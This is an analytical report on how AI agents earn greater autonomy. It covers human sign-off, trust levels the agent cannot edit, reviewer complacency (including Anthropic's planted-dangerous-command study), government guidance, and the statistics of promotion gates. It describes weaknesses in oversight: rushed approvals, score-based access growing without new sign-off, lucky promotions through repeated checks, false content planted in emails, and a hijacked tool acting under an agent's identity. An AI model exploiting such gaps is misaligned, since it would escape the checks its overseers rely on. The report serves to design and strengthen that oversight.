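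Sato's detailed rules let operators automate only the least urgent reductions. After a strongly negative event, a person must approve the reduction, so an agent that has just violated a policy keeps its level for later sessions until someone responds. This delay removes the main advantage of fast demotion. The approval rule also conflicts with the draft's introduction, which allows operators to automate reductions after this kind of event.

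#### What the person sees

When an agent's action needs a human decision, the person receives a summary of the agent's record with the request. The summary gives the five scores, their trends, the number of sessions, any pending recommendations and a plain sentence about each score. In the worked example, the person uses the same summary to decide on promotion. They can approve despite low scores or refuse despite high ones.

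A summary like this helps someone who would otherwise see only one proposed action and the agent's own explanation of it. But it may also make them less careful. In Sato's example, the agent meets an unfamiliar disruption and asks for help, and the summary describes "a strong behavioral track record", but most of that record comes from more familiar situations. If the person approves because the agent has a good judgement score, the approval raises that score further.

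Some human behaviour also counts against the agent, while the reviewer receives no corresponding score. When a person approves a request in under 30 seconds, the default rule treats this as evidence that the agent asked about something trivial, even if the reviewer was in a hurry and never read the request. If nobody answers an urgent request in time, the agent receives a strongly negative mark, which blocks any promotion for 30 days.

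#### More access without a new sign-off

The rule on human approval covers an agent's formal level, but operators can also write access rules that refer to the scores. In one of Sato's examples, an agent may read health information in a booking only while its self-assessment score is at least 0.75 and its judgement score is at least 0.70. A person must already have granted permission for that kind of data, but the agent then gains access whenever both scores are high enough, without a new human decision.

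Operators can reduce the number of required approvals in the same way. The design therefore combines human sign-off on each level, a limit that a person sets in advance, and thresholds within that limit. An agent's freedom in practice can grow considerably between two sign-offs.

### Keeping the trust level out of the agent's reach

A sign-off rule fails if an agent can change its own trust level. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *The Agentic Company OS*, propose a way to prevent this, in a position paper without deployment data. A company would keep its customer notes, working instructions and policies as text files in one shared repository, which both people and agents read. The file for each skill would record one of four trust levels:

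- Shadow: the agent drafts actions and never carries them out.
- Assist: a person approves each draft before the agent acts on it.
- Autonomous-sampled: the agent acts, and a person checks a sample of the results.
- Full: the agent acts freely, and people audit its work afterwards.

A sales agent could hold the full level for assessing new leads and the shadow level for negotiating contracts.

Agents may write to other parts of the repository, but they cannot change the trust-level fields. Only a person can raise a level. A program with fixed rules may lower one after a severe decline in results, and every change is recorded in the repository's history. When an agent tries to act on an outside system, ordinary code checks the skill's level in a verified copy of the files. The language model is not involved in the check, so text that misleads the model cannot alter the recorded level.

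Larsen and Moghaddam identify several remaining risks. An attacker might bypass the control on changes to the files, or plant false content in the emails that the system turns into trusted notes. The check also establishes only whether an agent may use a skill, and does not examine what the agent sends when using it.

A sign-off can also become outdated, because agents may revise the working instructions for a skill while its trust level stays the same. If the head of customer service approves the refund skill in March, the agent could be following quite different instructions by June under the same approval. An operator could prevent this with a rule like Zhang and Zhang's, which suspends a grant after any change the grant does not list.

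Larsen and Moghaddam also suggest that a company judge a pilot mainly by how quickly a skill reaches full autonomy, while checking how often the skill's results worsen or staff have to undo its deployment. A manager whose project depends on that measure has a reason to sign off on more autonomy.

### What a low correction rate can hide

The person who signs off usually relies on grades from other people. Weber and Taneja warn that a low correction rate may mean the agent is competent or the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. They connect less careful checking with automation complacency, the tendency of people who supervise a usually reliable machine to watch it less closely. They take the term from a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*.

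If reviewers never correct a good output by mistake, the measured rate is a simple product:

correction rate = error rate × share of errors that reviewers notice

In the earlier example, the refund desk's correction rate fell from 30% to 10% over four windows, which was enough for promotion. The agent may have improved, or it may have kept making 6 errors in every window of 20 while the staff noticed fewer and fewer of them. The head of customer service cannot tell which happened from the rates alone, so a sign-off based on them would add very little.

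People may also intervene less because the agent has improved. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session among Anthropic staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The success rate is more informative than the fall in interventions alone, though a Claude model judged which tasks had succeeded.

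### How carefully people approve

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. The high approval rate for permission requests does not by itself show carelessness, since most of those requests probably concern safe commands.

Many users also avoid permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, which can run programs and delete files. This fits Anthropic's earlier finding that experienced users turn on full automatic approval more often, though they also interrupt the agent more.

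People may be less involved in the work where mistakes are hardest to spot. In a sample of requests from Anthropic's business customers, people had some involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on complex ones. A Claude model estimated both figures and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the real shares may be lower.

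Anthropic also tested directly whether people notice dangerous requests. Through a research company, it paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which did no harm if approved.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If the refund desk's staff noticed errors at the overall rate of 13.6%, an agent that got 30% of its drafts wrong would have a correction rate of about 4%.

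Automatic screening software blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers stopped 6 of the 116 that it let through, so human review on top of the software added almost nothing for this kind of routine approval.

These numbers may not apply elsewhere. Anthropic published them to support a change to its own product that replaces most human approvals with the screening software. The testers worked in an artificial environment with no project of their own to lose, so they may have cared less than someone protecting a live system. The decline within a session also differs from the habits people form over months.

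None of the figures concern promotions. A promotion is a rare decision with a record to read, so it is more like approving a plan than approving a command, and people may examine it more closely. But that record often consists of hundreds of routine judgements, the kind people made badly in the experiment.

### Checking the reviewers

One remedy, which AIP allows, is to have one person approve an action and another grade the agent's reasoning, because the approver often works under time pressure. This works only if the grader is careful, and at the refund desk it would take staff time that could go towards grading more drafts.

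Another remedy is to plant errors. Weber and Taneja recommend periodic checks of this kind but have not tested them in their own system. The refund desk could mix drafts with known mistakes into the reviewers' normal work and count how many they catch, while keeping the planted drafts away from customers and out of the agent's record.

Suppose staff catch 5 of 10 planted errors and correct 10% of the agent's real drafts. They seem to notice about half of all errors, so the agent's true error rate is probably nearer 20%. This estimate is rough because, with only 10 planted errors, the share that staff really notice could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to three quarters. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, and reviewers who expect a test may be more careful than usual. At 5 graded drafts a week, 10 drafts with planted errors would add two weeks of reviewing.

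A firm can also monitor how its reviewers work. Weber and Taneja want operators to measure reviewers' engagement instead of assuming it, but they don't specify a measure or a minimum. Sato's log already records how long people take to decide. An operator could use those times to find reviewers who approve long documents within seconds, rather than only marking down the agent. Speed alone is weak evidence, since an experienced clerk may correctly settle a simple refund very fast. Operators can learn more by also planting errors and checking whether the fast reviewers miss more of them.

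Fewer requests may also help. The testers refused requests least often after they had seen many, so if a firm stops requiring approval for harmless actions, reviewers may look more closely at the rest. The experiment did not test whether people who receive fewer requests catch more of the dangerous ones. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems in person.

### What official guidance asks for

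*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) is guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries, which the American agency CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to increase the agents' access and independence in phases while people keep oversight. It also recommends using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand an agent's autonomy and when to reduce it after failures.

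Several of its recommendations concern sign-off. Designers should make sure that an agent approved for low-risk tasks cannot move into riskier ones by itself. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges, which matches Larsen and Moghaddam's rule on trust levels. When an agent behaves unexpectedly, the system should automatically restrict its permissions.

For individual actions, the agencies recommend that people be able to watch and interrupt a task, approve its decision steps, and audit and reverse its results. Moderate-stakes actions require agreement among several agents, and high-stakes actions also require a person's approval. Agreement among agents may be a weak safeguard if they share a model and therefore its mistakes.

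The advice on progressive deployment includes no thresholds and does not specify who should decide on promotions. An operator could follow it by having a person sign off on every promotion, or by having software apply limits that a person has set. But one of the guidance's invented scenarios shows why a single approval is not enough. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it installs the agent. Over time, other agents come to rely on it. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can change contracts and approve payments under the agent's trusted identity.

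In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice to begin with lower-risk uses before expanding autonomy, and asked for human approval of "high-impact or sensitive actions" rather than everything an agent does. Anthropic argues against rules that require people to approve every action, because they create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It wants regulators to look at whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but its experiment supports the point about routine approvals.

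Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for AI agents in 2026. Weber and Taneja regard such frameworks as too high-level to specify how a system moves between levels of autonomy. Once the European Union's AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, Article 14 will require providers to design those systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The design must also help those people stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system's output.

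## How much evidence does a promotion need?

Even if reviewers grade every output correctly, a record covers only a sample of an agent's work, and a small sample can make an agent look much better than it is. Suppose one agent gets 9 of 10 drafts right and another gets 90 of 100. Both score 90%, but an agent that is right only 70% of the time would still get at least 9 right in about 15% of sets of 10 drafts. It would get at least 90 right in fewer than 1 in 100,000 sets of 100.

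A lower confidence bound quantifies this difference. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the success rate that would give an agent a 5% chance of a record this good or better; a weaker agent would have a smaller chance. The bound is about 61% for 9 successes out of 10 and about 84% for 90 out of 100. An operator who requires a success rate of at least 80% therefore has good grounds to promote the agent with 100 results, but not the agent with 10.

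### How many clean results support a given success rate

The calculation is simplest for a clean record, which contains no failures. Assume that an agent succeeds with probability p each time and that its results are independent, so that one result does not change the chances of the next. It then gets n results in a row right with probability pⁿ. To support a success rate of 95%, the record must be long enough that an agent at exactly 95% would have at most a 5% chance of producing it:

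0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 = 58.4

The operator therefore needs 59 clean results. The same formula gives the other figures in the table.

| Success rate to support | Clean results needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 98% | 149 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the failure rate the operator will tolerate, which gives 300 for a rate of 1%.

Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, apply this formula to agents that run commands on a company's computers. They criticise the common rule of promoting an agent after ten clean approvals, because ten clean results cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%. That figure is an upper limit, not the chance that the next action fails, which is 1 in 12, or about 8%, if every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand.

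Taneja and Weber suggest that operators first decide what failure rate they can tolerate for each kind of action. Writing documentation might have a limit of 10%, which requires 29 results with no failures, while changing core business code might have a limit of 2%, which requires 149. Their software still applies one threshold to every kind of action.

### What one failure costs

If the operator allows one failure, an inadequate agent has more ways to pass, so the record must be longer. An agent at exactly 95% has at most one failure in n results with this probability:

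0.95ⁿ + n × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹

This probability first drops to 5% or less when n is 93, so one failure raises the requirement from 59 results to 93. For a success rate of 99%, one failure raises the requirement from 299 results to 473.

A longer test that allows some failures is more likely to pass a good agent. An agent whose true success rate is exactly 95% has at most a 5% chance of passing each gate in the next table, but the gates differ in how often they pass an agent whose true rate is 99%.

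| Failures allowed | Results needed | Chance that a 99% agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% |

Nuclear engineers use the same numbers when they estimate safety margins from repeated runs of a computer model. With 59 runs they use the most extreme output as their estimate, and with 93 they use the second most extreme. *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) found that the 59-run method overestimated the true value by about 41% in its test, compared with 21% for 153 runs, and recommended 153 runs as a reasonable compromise. An operator of an AI agent faces a similar choice, because requiring 59 clean results would reject almost half of the agents that succeed 99% of the time.

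### Trust scores based on the Beta distribution

Some schemes calculate a trust score with a Beta distribution, which describes how plausible each success rate between 0 and 1 is, given the record. Two numbers, α and β, determine its shape. Both usually start at 1, so every success rate is equally plausible at first. Each success adds 1 to α and each failure adds 1 to β. The mean, α ÷ (α + β), estimates the success rate.

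The mean alone does not show how much evidence lies behind it. *Earned Autonomy*, Schachter's essay about a system he built to manage his own agents, gives the example of Beta(9, 1) and Beta(90, 10). Both have a mean of 0.90, but the first corresponds to 8 successes and no failures, and the second to 89 successes and 9 failures. The success rate has a 95% probability of being above about 72% under the first distribution and above about 85% under the second.

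Schachter therefore measures uncertainty separately, as 2 ÷ (α + β). An agent may act alone on a type of task when the mean is at least 0.85 and the uncertainty is at most 0.15. Twelve clean approvals are enough to meet both, although a further calculation based on the stakes can still hold an action back. An approval also counts for less if the user had to edit the text. An output that the user changed by up to 15% adds 0.7 to α instead of 1, and one changed by 41% to 70% adds nothing. Schachter reports that agents had previously gained autonomy on work that users were quietly correcting, but he gives no data on the results.

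A simpler solution is to set the gate on the lower bound instead of the mean. For k successes in n results, the one-sided 95% lower bound is the 5th percentile of the Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution. *READY or Not* (2026) uses this bound to judge whether AI systems qualify to handle clinical cases on their own. The researchers use one set of data to choose a score threshold for accepting cases, freeze it, then calculate the bound from the accepted cases among 375 others. A system with few accepted cases gets a low bound even if it handled all of them correctly.

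#### SAFEFLOW's score

SAFEFLOW (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) is a control system that limits what information an agent may see and act on. It grades an agent's last 100 operations as successes or violations. If the mean of the resulting Beta distribution exceeds 0.98, a second, more trusted AI model may promote the agent by one level. Larger promotions require a longer window of 150, 200 or more operations.

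If every operation counts equally, an agent with one violation in its last 100 operations passes this gate, because 100 ÷ 102 is just over 0.98. The lower bound for such a record is only about 95%. A new agent can pass after 49 clean operations, which support a rate of about 94%. It would need 149 clean operations to support a rate of 98%.

In the actual design, operations on more sensitive information count for more. The weights depend on two constants, whose values Li and colleagues do not specify. Because α and β start at 1 whatever the weights are, the weights change how many operations a promotion needs. If each operation had a weight of 10, five clean operations would be enough, but at a weight of 0.1, a clean window of 100 would not be. An operator who adopts the formula has to choose the constants as carefully as the threshold.

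### What published thresholds support

The hackathon project *Earned Autonomy*, a customer-support agent that shares its name with Schachter's essay, has unusually explicit promotion rules. To move from detailed human review to one-click approval, a type of action needs a pass rate of 90% over at least 8 samples. To run without approval, it needs 95% over at least 12. With exactly 12 samples, only a perfect score reaches 95%, since 11 out of 12 is about 92%.

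For each gate, the next table shows a record that only just passes and the success rate that record supports. The calculation treats results as independent, ignores partly correct verdicts and gives all SAFEFLOW operations equal weight.

| Gate | Record that just passes | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Refund desk, correction rate of 10% | 18 of 20 | 72% |
| *Earned Autonomy*, one-click approval | 9 of 10 | 61% |
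| *Earned Autonomy*, no approval | 12 of 12 | 78% |
| AIP, Trusted | 46 of 50 | 83% |
| AIP, Autonomous | 49 of 50 | 91% |
| SAFEFLOW | 99 of 100 | 95% |

In every case, the true success rate could plausibly be well below the percentage in the gate. With a measured correction rate of 10%, for example, the refund desk's agent could plausibly have a true rate as high as 28%.

A score from a very short record can be well above or below an agent's true accuracy. In AIP's worked example, an agent becomes an Advisor after scoring 0.80 on ten verdicts. For a plain 8 out of 10, the two-sided 95% interval runs from roughly 44% to 97%, so the agent could be far worse than the 70% that the level requires, or good enough for the highest level. A mistaken promotion to Advisor does limited damage, since a person still approves everything an Advisor does.

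At the top of AIP's ladder, the accuracy threshold is 0.97, which means at least 49 correct in a window of 50. An agent whose true accuracy is 92% has about an 8% chance of meeting that threshold in a given window.

### Why repeated checks make a lucky promotion more likely

That 8% applies to a single window, but AIP recalculates an agent's accuracy after every verdict. By the 100th verdict, it has checked 51 overlapping windows of 50 verdicts, and an agent with a true accuracy of 92% has about a 30% chance of having reached 49 correct in at least one of them. By the 200th verdict, the chance is over 50%. One lucky window is enough for the agent to gain the level, though it may lose it later.

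Separate windows, like those in the Digital Apprentice, reduce the problem because they give the agent fewer chances to pass. Two hundred verdicts make only four separate windows of 50, and the same agent has a 29% chance of reaching 49 in at least one. AWS instead requires a high score throughout the window, so a brief peak does not lead to promotion.

A scan statistic is the largest number of events in any window of a fixed length. *Approximation for the distribution of extremes of one dependent stationary sequences* (2012) gives formulas for estimating how large this number is likely to be. An operator could use these formulas to set a threshold that accounts for all the windows the software will check.

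Extending a test after a disappointing result creates the same problem. An operator might plan to require 59 results with no failures, see one failure, and then continue to 93 because one failure in 93 would also be acceptable. Either rule alone gives an agent whose true success rate is exactly 95% at most a 5% chance of passing, but combining them this way raises that chance to about 7.5%.

A gate that requires an unbroken run of approvals doesn't limit the number of attempts. In the rule that Taneja and Weber propose, any rejection resets the count to zero. They calculate that an agent with a failure rate of 5% would need 392 approvals on average to achieve 59 in a row, and they present this as a drawback of the rule. Because attempts are unlimited, this agent will eventually pass, even though 5% is exactly the failure rate the gate should exclude. An agent that fails 10% of the time would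 need about 5,000 approvals on average.

Medical researchers have studied repeated checks for decades because they want to stop a trial early if a treatment clearly works. A standard test has a 5% chance of finding an effect that does not exist. According to the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis*, this rises to about 14% after five checks of the data, 37% after 100 and 53% after 1,000. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on website experiments, notes that the error rate can reach 100% if data collection may continue indefinitely.

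#### Tests that allow for repeated checks

If the operator knows in advance how many times they will check, they can use a stricter threshold at each check. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes a case in which ten checks raised the error rate from 5% to almost 20%. Using a threshold of 1.07% at each check brought the overall rate back to 5%.

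A sequential probability ratio test, developed by the statistician Abraham Wald during the Second World War, lets a tester check the evidence after every result. The tester compares two possible success rates and keeps a running total of which one fits the results better. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies the test to AI agents and gives an example that compares success rates of 90% and 80%. Under its settings, an agent passes after 20 successes with no failures, each failure adds about six to the number of successes required, and the test ends if the first five results are all failures. A pass does not establish a success rate of 90%, because an agent that succeeds 80% of the time has up to roughly a 10% chance of passing under these settings.

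Wald's method requires the tester to follow a stopping rule chosen beforehand. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes a newer family of methods, called anytime-valid, which remain reliable whenever the tester decides to stop. An operator who wants to support a success rate of 95% could use one as follows:

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. After each success, multiply the score by 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.04.
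3. After each failure, multiply it by 0.01 ÷ 0.05, or 0.2.
4. Allow promotion once the score reaches 20.

For an agent at exactly 95%, the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the operator checks. A clean record passes after 73 results and a record with one failure after 113, compared with 59 and 93 for tests of a fixed length. The test needs these extra results because it lets the operator check at any time. The 0.99 in the formula is the success rate the operator hopes the agent has. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time would pass after about 120 results on average.

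In a simulated school experiment from *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), checking the results 100 times without correction produced false positives 37.6% of the time. Anytime-valid methods lowered that rate to about 2%, but they are usually slower to detect a real effect than a single test of a fixed size.

### When similar results count as less evidence

All the sample sizes above assume independent results. If 59 customers ask for a refund on the same faulty kettle, an agent that handles the first request correctly will probably handle the others correctly. The record contains 59 results but is weak evidence about other products. Taneja and Weber therefore treat their sample sizes as minimums.

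The hackathon project makes this problem worse by counting each conversation as three samples. An AI judge separately scores whether the agent solved the problem, used the right tools and followed policy, so four refund conversations can supply all 12 samples needed for full autonomy. If the three scores always agree, the record contains only four independent results, and its lower bound falls from 78% to 47%.

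Survey statisticians use a standard formula for cases between these extremes:

effective number of results = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of results, m is the number in each group and r is the correlation within a group. With 12 results in groups of 3 and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 6. This is only an approximation for a pass rate near 100%, but it shows how much correlation within groups reduces the evidence.

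*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) uses a more careful method to test whether an agent improves after it edits itself. The agent attempted each task from 48 starting conditions, but the researchers compared the average result for each task and didn't treat the 48 attempts as independent. They also chose the tasks, the statistical test and its error rate before the agent began these attempts. An operator could similarly group refund requests by product or type of complaint and calculate the uncertainty from the groups.

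Results from two agents can also be correlated. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another. When both used the same model and at least one of them failed, both failed 90% of the time. The link was weaker when the agents used different models. This gives operators a reason not to count agreement between two copies of a model as two independent checks, although the experiment did not test AI graders.

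An anytime-valid test does not need independent results in the usual sense, as Bhardwaj and colleagues point out for their own version. It controls the risk of passing an agent whose chance of success on each task, given all earlier results, is never above 95%. But an agent that would fail on half of all other requests may still have an almost 100% chance of success on its tenth identical kettle refund, so it can validly pass the test if the set of tasks is too narrow.

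The more promotion decisions an operator makes, the more likely it is that some skill will pass by luck. If 100 skills all fall just short of the required success rate, and each has a 5% chance of passing, about 5 will be promoted. To keep the overall chance of any such mistake at 5%, the operator can divide that 5% among the skills. With ten skills, each is allowed a 0.5% chance, and the number of successes without a failure needed to support a 95% success rate rises from 59 to 104 per skill.

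### Why severe failures need their own limit

An error rate counts all errors equally. At the refund desk, 5% of drafts might contain a mistake that costs $2 to fix, an average of 10 cents per request. If 1 request in 1,000 leads to a $5,000 payment to a fraudster, the average cost is $5 per request, or 50 times as much. Yet a record of 59 results would have a 94% chance of containing no such payment.

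Even if severe failures get more weight in the average, one that has not yet occurred does not affect the score. Ruling out severe failures through clean results alone is also impractical, because supporting a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent clean results.

Even a low failure rate can produce many failures once an agent works unsupervised. Taneja and Weber calculate that an agent with a failure rate of 0.5% has a 99.3% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 actions. They suggest starting from the number of failures an operator could accept over a period such as a quarter. To have at most a 5% chance of any severe failure in 1,000 actions, an operator would need a rate of about 1 in 19,500, which would take roughly 58,000 results without a severe failure to demonstrate.

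One practical response is to count severe failures separately and allow none. Bhardwaj and colleagues divide an agent's rules into hard and soft ones. Breaking a hard rule even once is a breach, but the agent may break a soft rule if it recovers within a set number of steps. The refund desk could have a hard rule against paying an account that does not belong to the customer, and a soft rule against impoliteness that allows an impolite draft if the agent corrects it before sending.

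SAFEFLOW immediately removes an agent's access to information at the level it mishandled. However, one violation in 100 equally weighted operations still meets the promotion threshold, so the supervising model could promote the agent again right after demoting it. An added requirement, such as a minimum waiting period or a human investigation after any severe violation, would prevent this.

Taneja and Weber do not allow promotion for actions that nobody can undo, however many clean results a system has. Their software sorts actions into 33 classes and always keeps 13 of them blocked or under human control, including deleting repositories, reading credentials and changing access rights.

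## Why does a restricted system produce so little evidence?

At 5 graded results a week, the refund desk needs about 12 weeks to collect 59 results with no failures, enough to support a success rate of 95%. Supporting 99% takes 299 such results, or 60 weeks. If the firm decides at the start to allow one failure, it needs 93 results to support 95%, which takes 19 weeks.

### How the limits multiply

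The rate at which a record grows is the product of three numbers:

graded results per week = cases per week × share the system attempts × share that people grade

The refund desk receives 40 requests a week. The firm lets the agent draft replies to a quarter of them, and staff grade half of the drafts, which gives 40 × ¼ × ½ = 5 graded drafts a week. The share that the system attempts also depends on its capability. If half of the 10 permitted requests include photographs that the agent cannot read, it produces only 5 drafts, and staff grade 2 or 3 of them.

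| Situation at the refund desk | Graded results a week | Weeks for 59 results | Weeks for 299 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 5 | 12 | 60 |
| The agent can handle only half of its 10 requests | 2.5 | 24 | 120 |
| Staff grade every draft | 10 | 6 | 30 |
| The agent drafts a reply to every request | 20 | 3 | 15 |
| The agent drafts every reply and staff grade them all | 40 | 2 | 8 |

Doubling any of the three numbers halves the wait, but the drawbacks differ. Grading every draft takes staff time and adds no risk to customers. Letting the agent draft every reply adds little risk as long as a person still decides what to send, but it gives staff 20 drafts a week to grade instead of 5.

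The firm cannot raise the number of refund requests, which limits how quickly it can gather evidence, whatever the system is permitted to do. Even if the system attempted every request and all the results were graded, collecting the 2,995 clean results that support a success rate of 99.9% would take 75 weeks. For a fault that occurs once a month, collecting 59 results would take almost five years. This is one reason *From Reactive to Autonomous* warns network teams against automating rare, complex incidents first, which it says leads to impressive demonstrations with little practical value.

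Slow grading can limit how much evidence an agent produces even when it has plenty of work. In AIP's worked example, staff grade 10 requests in the first two weeks but only 52 in the first six months, or about 2 a week. At that rate, 299 results would take nearly three years. The documentation also describes an engineer who goes on holiday while the agent files five requests, which expire ungraded. It concludes that the agent loses only time and cannot get stuck permanently this way, but that is true only if somebody eventually resumes grading.

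### Why a weak system stays unproven

The formula treats the three numbers as fixed, but people can change how much they use a system. Suppose the refund desk's staff find that correcting the agent's drafts takes longer than writing their own replies. If they pass it only 5 requests a week, the wait for 59 results doubles to 24 weeks, and the agent has even less chance to show that it has improved.

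A restricted system may also improve more slowly. Weber and Taneja's Digital Apprentice stores each human correction and retrieves relevant ones when the agent produces later outputs. Once enough corrections have built up, the firm can also use them to retrain the model. An agent that people rarely use receives few corrections, so it has little to learn from.

*Agentic Autonomy is a Trust Score* (Moses, 2026) describes this pattern from the point of view of Monte Carlo, a company that sells data-monitoring software. If an agent's starting level of autonomy is too cautious, users do not engage with it, and the team concludes that agents are not ready when the real problem was the setting. Monte Carlo itself had the opposite problem. It released an agent that set up monitors without human review, and where customers had not first defined what they wanted, the agent acted quickly on too little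 context. Customers stopped using the feature, and the company withdrew the automatic mode. Moses gives no figures for either pattern, but together they suggest that an operator cannot solve the shortage of evidence just by granting more freedom at the start.

In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model a similar loop between reputation and work in markets where AI agents sell services. They describe an agent's reputation by its level (how good its ratings are) and its maturity (how much evidence supports those ratings). They assume, rather than infer from market data, that a better or longer record brings an agent at least as much work, and usually more, so a successful agent builds its record faster.

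Staff who distrust an agent may also give it only the easiest requests. Its correction rate then falls even though the agent hasn't improved, and the record contains almost nothing about the requests it would face after a promotion.

### What a restricted record leaves out

A longer record does not help if it contains the wrong kind of action. An agent that reads files accurately may still overwrite the wrong one. In the AWS design, an agent promoted from the read-only tier needs a person's approval for high-risk writes but not for lower-risk ones. It can therefore make its first unapproved changes when its record contains only reads.

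Statisticians call a related difficulty the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. If a judge keeps a defendant in custody, nobody can learn whether that person would have returned to court after release.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, illustrates the problem with a lending company he once advised, which wanted to know whether an AI system could make better loan decisions than its staff. If staff had approved a loan that the system would have refused, the company could check whether the borrower repaid. But it had no way to check the loans that only the system would have approved, because staff had refused them and there were no repayments to examine.

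Suppose staff approved 60 of 100 applications. The system would have approved 50 of those 60, and 5 of those 50 loans ended in default. It would also have approved 20 applications that staff refused. If all 20 of those applicants had repaid, the system's default rate would be 5 out of 70, or 7%. If all 20 had defaulted, it would be 25 out of 70, or 36%. The company's data cannot narrow that range without further assumptions. If staff had refused every application, the range would run from 0% to 100%. An operator who forbids an action entirely and has no other evidence about it is in the same position.

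An exact estimate is possible under stricter conditions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on two:

- Missing at random: among cases with the same recorded details, whether anyone observes the outcome does not depend on what the outcome would be.
- Strict overlap: every kind of case has a real chance of being observed.

A loan officer who notices something that is not in the file can break the first condition, that the data include everything that influenced the decision. A forbidden action always breaks the second, that every action has some chance of being observed. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections for biased samples often fail even when the data include everything the decision-makers knew. The paper proposes filling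 in some of the missing outcomes using cases on which experts decide consistently, which works only as well as the experts' judgement.

An AI system's own choices can also hide outcomes. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) models a system that scores each case and accepts only those above a threshold, so its scores determine which outcomes people see. Similarly, if a refund agent passed every difficult request to staff and the firm later told it to handle those requests too, its record would contain no results for that work.

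#### Grades instead of outcomes

Unlike the lender, staff at the refund desk can grade a draft that nobody sends, by checking whether it cites the right policy or offers the right amount. But some mistakes become visible only after the firm acts on a draft. If the agent proposes to pay a customer and a clerk refuses because the claim looks suspicious, the firm may never learn whether the customer was honest. The refusal counts as a correction either way, so the agent's correction rate rises even if the clerk was wrong.

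Withholding an action does show what happens without it. In AIP's example, one of the first ten requests is for extra capacity to fix a shortage that disappears by itself within two minutes. Because nobody acted on the diagnosis, staff can mark it as a false alarm, but they cannot see whether the proposed change would have worked or what else it might have broken.

Evidence is also limited when people and an AI system decide together. D'Amour describes a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues for a randomised trial in which staff decide some cases with AI advice and others without it. The trial can measure which arrangement makes better decisions, even though many outcomes stay hidden, but it can give only a range for how well the AI system would decide alone. Similarly, if a refund desk's staff do better with the agent's drafts, that is useful to know, but it doesn't measure how the agent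 would perform alone.

### Gates that a system cannot pass

Some gates ask for evidence that a system cannot produce at its current level, so waiting longer never helps.

For example, Weber and Taneja require a lower correction rate than three windows earlier, which an agent that staff never correct cannot achieve. The rule can favour a weaker agent over a better one. Suppose the refund desk uses windows of 20 drafts with a 10% limit on corrections, and the agent's underlying correction rate never changes. The table gives the chance that a later window's correction rate is both within the limit and lower than three windows earlier.

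| Underlying correction rate | Chance of meeting both conditions |
|---|---|
| 10% | 36% |
| 2% | 24% |
| 0% | 0% |

The agent with a rate of 10% does best because its results vary more, so its later window is more likely to look like an improvement. Any exception to the rule should therefore cover every agent that has stayed below the limit throughout, not only those with no corrections.

A different deadlock occurs when a gate requires completed actions and the current level forbids them. If an agent is only allowed to propose changes, and promotion requires 20 completed changes, the agent can never be promoted. AIP avoids this by requiring only graded proposals for the move from Observer to Advisor. It requires completed actions only after that move, when the agent can carry them out with a person's approval.

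However, an administrator can recreate the deadlock through the settings for individual resources. AIP's documentation gives example settings in which new agents can work on a test cluster, but only Trusted agents can change the live one. Under those settings, an agent with work only on the live cluster would reach Advisor through its graded proposals but advance no further, because it would need 20 completed actions and could not complete any. An administrator who copies the settings therefore has to give each agent some work on the test cluster.

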